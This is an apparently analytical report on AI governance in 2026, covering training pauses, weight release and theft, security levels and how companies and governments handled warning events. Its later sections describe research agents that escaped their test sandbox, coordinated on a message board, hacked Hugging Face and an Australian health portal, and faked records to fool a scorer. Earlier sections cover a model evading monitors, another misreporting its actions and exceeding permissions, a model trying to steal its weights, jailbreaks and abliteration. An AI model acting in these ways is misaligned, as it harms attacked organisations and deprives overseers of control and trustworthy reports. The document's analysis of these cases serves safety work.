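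Zvi Mowshowitz supports the idea but doubts it has enough force. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also thinks a company determined to game a mandatory risk report could do so. An evaluator who finds a false claim can embarrass the company, but if the company disagrees, only someone with legal power can stop the run.

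Lifland supports giving the government that power but expects many contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research than make the pace of progress depend on safety cases. Inspectors can count computers more easily than they can judge a model's intentions. But a limit on computing power would apply equally to well-understood and dangerous models, so it can't replace a decision about whether a particular model is safe to train.

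### Whether a pause leads to a faster jump

One objection to pausing training is that computing power builds up during the pause. If companies keep buying chips, they can make one large leap when they resume instead of several smaller ones, and people lose the chance to learn from the models in between.

Suppose the largest training run a company can afford grows fourfold each year. Without a pause, the company trains a model of size 1 this year, 4 next year and 16 the year after. If it skips next year's model, it goes from 1 to 16. But a six-week pause makes the next run only about 17% larger than it would have been. The objection is therefore weak against the delays of 2026, and much stronger against a pause of several years in which chip production continues.

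The word "unused" is also a little misleading, because computing time can't be saved for later. Instead, the stock of processors grows during a pause, along with any better training methods that researchers find. A pause in pre-training alone leaves researchers free to find those methods, so it gains less time and allows a larger jump. Limiting capability research and chip purchases as well would reduce the jump, but at a much higher cost.

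Time spent on safety might still make a larger jump worth accepting. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage's systems won't destroy humanity. A company that uses a pause to build better monitors is in a stronger position when it resumes training, but using the pause to prepare a larger run only postpones the danger.

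Companies can also control the jump by resuming in steps. In the example, the company could train the model of size 4 after its pause, study it for three months, and only then train the model of size 16. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it tested its safeguards on smaller training runs before starting the largest one. Competing companies will be tempted to skip the intermediate step, so a law that imposed a pause would also need to limit how fast companies could scale up afterwards.

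## Release and theft of model weights

A company can pause, retrain or delete a model only while it controls every copy. Customers normally send requests over the internet to a model running on the company's servers and receive only its answers. This lets the company refuse requests, look for misuse, fix a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. Once someone else has a copy of the weights, the company can do none of these things to that copy and cannot recall it.

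Companies can also choose forms of access between keeping a model to themselves and publishing its weights.

| Form of access | What the company can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Stop all use and delete the weights | What the model has already done, including work on its successors |
| Selected customers, through servers | Cut off any customer | The answers and programs those customers already have |
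| The public, through servers | Cut off everyone | The same for millions of users, some of whom now depend on the model |
| Open weights | Stop offering the download and publish a corrected version | Every copy already made |

Internal use of a model is the easiest kind to end. OpenAI has deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role in the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). This didn't disappoint any customers, because none relied on the model.

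### The release decisions of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. It explained in *Path to Astra* that by 1 September it had concluded the model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which had been only a possibility in August. Given the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that selected organisations got access first, on 3 September, and that paying users and developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems.

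These limits depend partly on Astra's training and partly on the software around it. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers, and stricter rules for suspicious accounts. A thief who copied the weights would not be bound by the classifiers or account rules and could retrain the model to stop refusing, so the 91.5% refusal rate does not show how a stolen copy would behave.

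OpenAI also checked whether Astra would misbehave on its own, using a test modelled on the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instruct it to, which makes its good record a little less reassuring. OpenAI responded by monitoring all outside use in which Astra operates tools, and it can correct that monitoring later because the model runs on the company's servers.

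OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it in late September. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

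Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain described a conflict between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI is still working on the underlying model. The decision not to launch protected customers, but the weights still exist, and OpenAI has to guard them and control how its staff use them.

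OpenAI itself set the standard for GPT-6.1 Astra and decided that the model had not met it. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argued that independent bodies should help companies set thresholds in advance, with a margin of safety, and decide when a model has reached one. OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes reject a model without such a body, but not what OpenAI would do if the faults were less obvious or a competitor had just released something better.

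The US government made the decision in the case of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

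Anthropic considers the original danger small. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. If Anthropic is right, the government acted quickly on weak evidence, and users lost access for less than three weeks because of the mistake. Such mistakes are tolerable with a hosted model, because officials can restore access as easily as they remove it. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them before the order, and the new classifier would not have covered the copies they ran themselves.

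Shutting off a hosted model still disrupts the people who rely on it. Companies that resold access to Fable 5 had to stop as well, and Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether the model would return. The law firm Steptoe warned against letting anything critical depend on a single model. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it. If hospitals and tax offices had used a model for three years, a government that tried to withdraw it would be closer to what Alfour calls a soft point of no return, even though the company could switch the model off just as easily.

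Anthropic complains that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify action, and is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the June bypass would score very low for added ability. An agreed scale could make needless suspensions and dangerous delays less likely, provided someone other than the developer checks the scores.

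### Open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* summarises their case. The companies accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as strong as those attackers use, and that open models let more people find and repair flaws. Open models also tend to cost less, and users can adapt them to their needs.

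Hugging Face relied on open models to defend itself that same month because the safeguards on Anthropic's models had misclassified its investigation as an attack and blocked it. This is good evidence for part of this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer special access to known defenders, which could solve the same problem without publishing weights. But a defender has to get that access before an attack, and a small hospital may not know to apply.

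Dario Amodei, whose company did not sign the letter, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. The main evidence for his view is that users can easily remove an open model's safeguards. A process called abliteration stops a model from refusing requests of any kind. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version without its refusals. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models.

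Mindgard also got past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a week. The model then produced dangerous material about weapons and attacks, and created an assistant with fewer restrictions than itself. Mindgard sells protection against such failures. Closed models can be jailbroken too, but their developers can do more about it afterwards. Anthropic could add a classifier for every user of Fable 5. Moonshot could publish a safer Kimi, but people who preferred the old one could keep it. Moonshot also could not see who was misusing private copies, whereas Anthropic has found and banned users whose requests could have supported the development of biological weapons.

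Removing a model's refusals does not make it more capable, so an open model that contains little knowledge about viruses poses little danger with or without safeguards. The danger depends on what the model can do and on whether something equally capable is already public. If ten open models can write a certain kind of attack program, an eleventh adds little risk, so the irreversible decision is to publish the first one.

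A developer can make that decision more safely by offering the model through its servers for a few months, watching how people misuse it, and publishing the weights only if the results are reassuring. This delays publication, but publishing too early can't be corrected. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in July 2025 for the second time in four weeks, this time saying it wanted to run more safety tests before publishing weights it could not take back.

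### What a four-month lag is worth

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. METR's data imply that the length of tasks AI can complete also doubles about every four months, so the best open models would be roughly one doubling behind. If a company withholds a dangerous model and nobody restrains the open developers, they will probably release one about as capable within months. Withholding the model delays public access, and the value of that delay depends on how people use it.

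Suppose a new model could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, defenders with access to it can repair half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, and an equally good open model appears after 120 days. If defenders get access immediately, attackers using the open model will find about 62 flaws left. If defenders get access after 90 days, 500 will be left, and if they never get it, all 1,000 will remain. A staged release that starts with defenders, as with Mythos 5 and the strongest version of Astra, therefore makes much better use of the time before an open model catches up than keeping the new model secret. It helps less against dangers that software repairs can't fix. For example, four months would be very little time to stockpile vaccines.

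The lag for a particular dangerous skill may also differ from the average. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall but beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. This is the developer's own claim, but an open model could well be level with closed ones at one dangerous skill and a year behind at another. Governments would need to measure the lag for each skill they worry about.

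The four-month lag reflects a period in which companies have released most of their best models, and a model that a company withholds may keep its lead for longer. If the lag is measured from one public release to the next, it leaves out the time the closed model's developer spent using it before release. A company that uses a model internally for three months before releasing it would then be seven months ahead of the open developers. Competitors can also learn from a released model by collecting its answers, which they can't do if they have no access to the model.

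A longer lag would not always be good, because if only a few companies and agencies had the best models for years, they might gain the lasting advantage over everyone else that Barak fears. Giving only defenders access for four months carries much less of that risk, particularly if the restriction ends on a fixed date.

### How well companies guard their weights

Withholding a model does no good if somebody steals it. According to RAND (2024), thieves would want the weights in particular because having them avoids the expense of training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights could therefore generate more than 15 trillion tokens for $78 million. The thief would still need suitable computers and would have to know how the model's parts fit together, though it might be possible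 to infer this from the weights.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker it should usually stop. RAND's report covers 38 distinct ways to obtain the weights and estimates which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop |
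|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals who look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders such as dishonest employees |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Companies do not publish their security levels. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that some might have begun on SL4, and that a few were far lower. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American companies to be able to reach SL5 by about 2028. Her estimate is informal and dates from May 2025, but more recent evidence gives little reason to think that any company has reached SL5.

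The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes several security failures in 2026. In July, three researchers from a security firm used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the repository that holds most of the company's code. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Later that month, a cybersecurity startup said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models.

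If the reports are accurate, an organised criminal group could probably have got as far as those small firms did, so parts of both companies fell short of SL3. None of these intruders is known to have reached the weights, which companies usually guard more closely than office systems. OpenAI says it keeps its weights out of the repository. In August it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security, according to one person familiar with the matter. It also encrypts the saved copies of Astra and similar models. Anthropic cited the security of its weights as one reason for delaying its next training run. These steps probably raised both companies' security levels, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

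SL5 also conflicts with selling access, because customers reach a model over the internet and the most secure computers aren't connected to it. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND thought current methods were unlikely to secure future models that must interact with the internet. Thiergart leaves open whether a company could serve customers at SL5. A company might therefore have to choose between protecting its best model from a determined state and selling access to it, which pays for the next model.

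Few thefts of weights are publicly known. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Several well-known thefts did not involve weights. In January 2026, for example, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of documents about the company's AI technology to benefit China.

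The short list is weak evidence that weights are safe. A state that stole a model would keep quiet about it, and OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents were attacking another company. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, says he is "90% sure" that Chinese spies already work there. This is one man's judgement, and a spy on the staff might not have access to the weights. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress who represents part of Silicon Valley, has sent letters to the AI companies about the security of their models. Companies don't have to answer a letter from a single member, so a duty to report thefts to the government would be a surer way to find out about them.

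Withholding model weights prevents misuse only if every company with a similar model keeps its weights secure. If four companies have similar models and each has an independent 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of them will. Excellent security at three of the companies can't make up for poor security at the fourth, which is an argument for a legal minimum standard of security.

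### Limiting outgoing data

The size of a frontier model helps a company protect its weights from theft. RAND estimates that such models take up terabytes, while a customer's answer takes up a few thousand bytes. A company can therefore limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights, which slows any attempt to copy the whole model over the network. Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, but about 9 days at 10 megabits a second.

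The response window, *W*, for this kind of theft is the time the transfer takes. The table compares it with response times of one hour and one week. OpenAI now aims for a one-hour response when its monitors detect a serious breach by its agents, and it took roughly a week to notice the July attack.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Response within an hour | Response after a week |
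|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.2 hours to spare | Almost 7 days too late |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 21 hours to spare | 6 days too late |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 9.2 days to spare | 2.3 days to spare |

With the strictest limit, even a company that took a week to notice the copying could stop it when about three quarters of the model had been copied. A partial set of weights is worth far less than a whole one, but a competitor could still study it.

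A busy company can't set such a low limit on its whole service. Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI is 10 trillion tokens a day. At four bytes a token, that is 3.7 gigabits a second of ordinary text, enough to fill a terabyte in 36 minutes. The company would have to divide its computers into about 400 groups, each limited to 10 megabits a second, and also monitor the total. Pictures and video would need much more capacity, so they might have to come from computers that don't hold the most dangerous weights.

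A network limit has other weaknesses. A thief needs only the smallest version of the model that is still useful, which may be well under a terabyte. Researchers also move large files as part of their work, so a company needs strict rules about which computers can read the weights. RAND thinks such rules are practical because most staff who use a model never need to copy it and can work through an interface that doesn't let them. A network limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying files out of the building, which is why the higher security levels cover people and premises as well.

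### Distillation, stolen ideas and escape

A competitor can get some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six AI companies based in China had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

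Distillation produces a new model that imitates the original, usually imperfectly, and the new model's developer still has to pay for training. The original company can interrupt distillation by closing the accounts that collect the answers, but it can't stop a theft of weights once they have been copied. Limits on outgoing data barely affect distillation, because ten billion tokens of answers take up only about 40 gigabytes and the answers are the product the company sells. A company that offers a model to the public can make distillation slower and more expensive, but probably can't prevent it.

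Thieves may also want the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these are spread across code, messages and people's memories, rather than stored in one file as weights are. An employee could give some of them away in a short conversation. A thief can't run stolen ideas directly, and needs computers and time to train a model that uses them. But the ideas could be useful for every later model the thief trains, while stolen weights gradually go out of date.

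A model might also steal its own weights. Newman and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, sometimes took extremely harmful actions in tests, such as trying to steal its weights. Anthropic did not consider this a major new risk, but it gave the model stronger protection against theft. An attempt in a staged test is weak evidence that a model could get past real defences. Still, Thiergart wants companies to treat their models as insiders who might be dishonest. She doesn't believe any system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but thinks strong containment could give people time to find something better.

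The limit on outgoing data works against an escaping model just as it does against a human thief. But the model may already be working inside the secured computers, perhaps on the security software itself, which makes defense harder. A human thief will also usually have a use for the model and a reason to keep it under control, whereas a model that copied itself out might have no human controlling it. It would still need computers to run on, so people who failed to stop it leaving might still be able to find and stop it there.

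### When a theft would be final

Most thefts of model weights would not be points of no return for humanity, even though nobody can undo a completed theft. Suppose a company is six months ahead and a competitor steals its best model. The lead falls to zero that day. If the competitor then improves its copy at four fifths of the company's pace, the company will be 2.4 months ahead after a year. If criminals steal a model four months before an equally capable open model is released, they can misuse those abilities four months earlier than they otherwise could. That could do great harm, but defenders would soon have faced the same abilities anyway.

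A theft could be a point of no return if a single use of the stolen model were enough to cause a catastrophe and defences weren't ready. Four months' warning matters a great deal if a country needs three months to prepare. A theft could also be a point of no return if AI were already doing most AI research and a lead of a few months were enough to decide who controlled the technology. In that case, the thief would need a great many computers. In an earlier example, the computers that trained a model could run 116,000 copies of it. A criminal group with a thousandth of that computing power could run only 116 copies, while a large state might run as many as the original developer.

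Misalignment would make a theft more dangerous. Suppose a company finds that its model has aims nobody intended, and keeps it switched off while researchers look for a remedy. A thief may not know about the problem, or may not believe in it, and could run the model at once. The company would then have passed its own point of no return for that model, because it could no longer keep the model switched off. Governments might still be able to respond if they could find the thief's computers or reach an agreement with the state that owned them.

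Good security would still matter if competitors already had equally good models because, as Thiergart points out, it also protects against sabotage. She argues that once AI does most of the research, a leading company might never catch up if an enemy secretly damaged its models or training data. Publishing the weights would not remove this danger, because an enemy could still corrupt the next model during training.

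A company also has to start building its defences long before it has the model they are meant to protect. Thiergart describes SL5 as a huge building project that ought to take one to two years, with help from government. Suppose it takes 24 months, and in 18 months the company expects to finish a model that a major state would make every effort to steal. To be ready in time, the company had to start work six months ago. It can still avoid the gap by starting now and delaying the training run by six months, but once it has trained the model, a state could steal it before the defences are finished.

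## How companies and governments respond to warning events

Security that takes two years to build is easy to put off until something goes wrong. Many people expect governments to treat AI the same way and act only after a warning event, an incident short of catastrophe that clearly shows a danger. Such an incident helps only if someone notices it, traces it to the right cause and changes a decision because of it, all before it is too late to respond.

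Each of these steps can fail separately. Agents may break into a computer and leave only a few lines in a log that nobody reads. Staff who read the log may blame a software flaw and fix it while the agents look for another. Staff may also know roughly what the agents are doing and let the work continue, because stopping is expensive or because nobody on duty thinks it is serious. OpenAI made a version of each of these mistakes in the summer of 2026.

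### The attack on Hugging Face

In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training tasks, each agent was supposed to work alone and without the internet. On 12 May, an agent couldn't find a file it needed, so it left a note in an internal software store asking other agents for the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet.

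OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report. The last column gives the number of days until 20 July, when OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack.

| Date | What people saw | What OpenAI did | Days left |
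|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet | The leaders of the July response did not learn why this mattered | About 55 |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the software store | Staff took it offline and repaired it, then resumed testing on 7 July | 15 |
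| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by unknown AI agents | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was safe | 4 |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and found the link a day later | 1 |

On 5 July the security team fixed a real flaw, and the repair happened to wipe the message board. But the team treated that flaw as the whole problem. By 8 July, agents had found other flaws, regained internet access and built a new board. The weeks of delay may also have made the agents' behaviour worse. OpenAI later found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the agents' more elaborate cheating.

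The July test, called ExploitGym, asked tens of thousands of agents to break into programs by using a particular flaw in each. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks may be impossible to complete using the assigned flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

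The agents divided the work among themselves, and one, PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents persuaded others to gather information for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions and joined anyway. A few refused, including one that called the hacking "clearly unethical".

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of an AI system that sorts its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that the company did not know which model had powered the attack. It might have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model without any. A legislator who read this the next day could reasonably have called for tighter checks on AI companies' customers or limits on open models, but neither would have stopped the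 attack, which came from agents in OpenAI's own test.

OpenAI was also somewhat lucky to discover its part in the attack. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate intrusion, in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI learned of its role nine days after the attack began and announced it on 21 July.

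### What the agents wanted

The August reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver". Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work at METR and one at Redwood Research, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers within hours of setting up the board. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they looked for ways to fool it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the press had often described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test.

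The accounts overlap more than this suggests, because OpenAI also reports that many agents continued the attack to satisfy the scorer after they already had the right answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they wanted answers, OpenAI could do much to address the problem by keeping answers out of reach. If they were trying to fool whatever judged them, future agents might do the same to any test or monitor they learned about. The transcripts give some support to this second worry. In about 7% of them, agents had managed to fake part of the record of their own actions. These were small trials, and in the reasoning that investigators read, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people, but methods that work on a scorer could still be used on people.

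There is more agreement about the impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task can't be done. That should make this failure rarer, though a model can still meet an obstacle that its training didn't cover.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they would study, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add. The investigators could not run the main model. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their remit excluded the events of May and OpenAI's handling of the incident, so their report is good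 evidence about what the agents did in July but can't explain why staff failed to stop them earlier.

### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

An earlier break-in caused much less commotion, and people took far longer to learn of it. In June, OpenAI gave an agent an internal test that involved researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get data from one Australian government body, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and opened non-public files. The government believes the agent saw no personal information.

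OpenAI gave notice of the breach on 10 September, Australian time. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament in November, the breach happened early on 19 June in Australia, 83 days before the notice. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days because it uses the American date for the breach, 18 June, and the Australian date for the notice.

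If a more dangerous AI had been copying itself during such a delay, and the number of copies had doubled every week, one copy would have become 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 after 84 days, or 12 weeks. This example is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the agent in Australia copied itself or kept any access. The last column of the table applies the same doubling rate to each stage of the real delay.

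| Stage | Australian dates | Days | Copies by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | 210 |
| From the record until OpenAI emailed the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | 3,700 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 | 9,000 |

OpenAI found its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal only when it went back through records of billions of agent runs. It then spent most of a month "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent its warning to a public inbox for security tips, where nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also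 wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

An intrusion that leaves few traces is hard to find. The attackers at Hugging Face left more than 17,000 recorded events, while the agent in Australia read some files and created a small test file. If a future system tries to avoid attention, its intrusion will probably look more like the Australian case, and the victim may not be the one who reports it.

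Anthropic had also been slow to find out what its agents had done. On 30 July it disclosed three breaches it had found in its own records, the earliest from April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. That total depends on what companies and users choose to reveal, so it doesn't measure how common such incidents are.

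### Whether people learn from warnings

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that warning events will save anyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in 2025 to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attack that people could survive. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might respond that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent AI would have seen through the trick.

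Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to bad news. They predict that sceptics will point out that an AI's first escape attempt happened in a contrived test, and that people will treat a slightly more competent attempt a year later as nothing new. Even people who take an incident seriously may be unable to learn much from it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced it to probable causes in the wiring and cooling system and redesigned the spacecraft. Nobody can yet trace an AI's behaviour to its causes in such detail, so developers retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

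The main historical example is COVID-19. Scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, but the possibility alone might have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. By August 2025, they mostly had not. The example is fair but selective, because the pandemic also led to vaccines within a year. Governments responded quickly to the disease that was killing people but neglected the research that might cause the next pandemic. After an AI disaster, they could similarly improve their defences against hacking while the development of more powerful models continued.

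Aviation is the best counterexample. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where controllers did not keep aircraft apart, and all 128 people aboard died. In August 1958, Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and put it in charge of air traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves praise the agency, whose detailed crash investigations help keep fatal accidents below one per twenty million flying hours.

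Congress still took almost 26 months to act, even with added pressure from two more collisions in the spring of 1958. During that time the danger grew only as fast as air traffic did. At the recent pace, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would grow about 90-fold in 26 months (six and a half doublings of four months each). A collision is also hard to misread, since investigators have the wreckage and nobody disputes the deaths. The July attack killed no one, and the people who studied it most closely still disagree about the motive. Aviation shows that legislators can learn from accidents, but they had decades and many crashes to learn from.

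*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the investigators of the July attack, calls it a major warning that "might be the last one we get". This is a personal opinion, but the agents' interest in faking their own records gives some support for it. If later agents become better at hiding their actions than staff are at detecting them, people could discover the next serious incident too late.

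### The response by December 2026

OpenAI also calls the July attack a "warning shot" and says it shows that today's models could cause loss-of-control incidents. It did not blame hackers or conclude that a smarter model would have behaved. Within weeks, it quarantined the research model, paused some training and extended its monitoring. In this case, Yudkowsky and Soares were too pessimistic about whether a company would interpret the warning correctly. But OpenAI may not have drawn a strong enough conclusion, since its agents got around their restrictions again in September.

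The US government moved more slowly. In mid-September, two months after the attack, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress, while President Trump still opposed regulation. A day later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had almost lost its chance to pass a law before the November elections. Three senators from both parties had begun work on a safety bill. Their main motive, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the worried Anthropic researcher, which would mean that his resignation influenced them more than the attack by 700 agents did.

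Later in September, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump on outside and internal safety auditors. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* points out that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. That deadline falls more than five months after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. If the deadline rests only on the accord, the government can't punish a company that misses it.

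The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could save days if an agent from one country broke into computers in the other. But a government has to learn of an incident before it can warn the other, and Australia's experience suggests that the companies may take the longest to pass on a warning.

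Some measures that look like responses to the attack began before it became public. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but the inquiry was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its role, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state had finished it by April 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). These earlier efforts still matter because a state with a law ready can act sooner than one that starts drafting after an attack. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people use a crisis well only if they have prepared for it.

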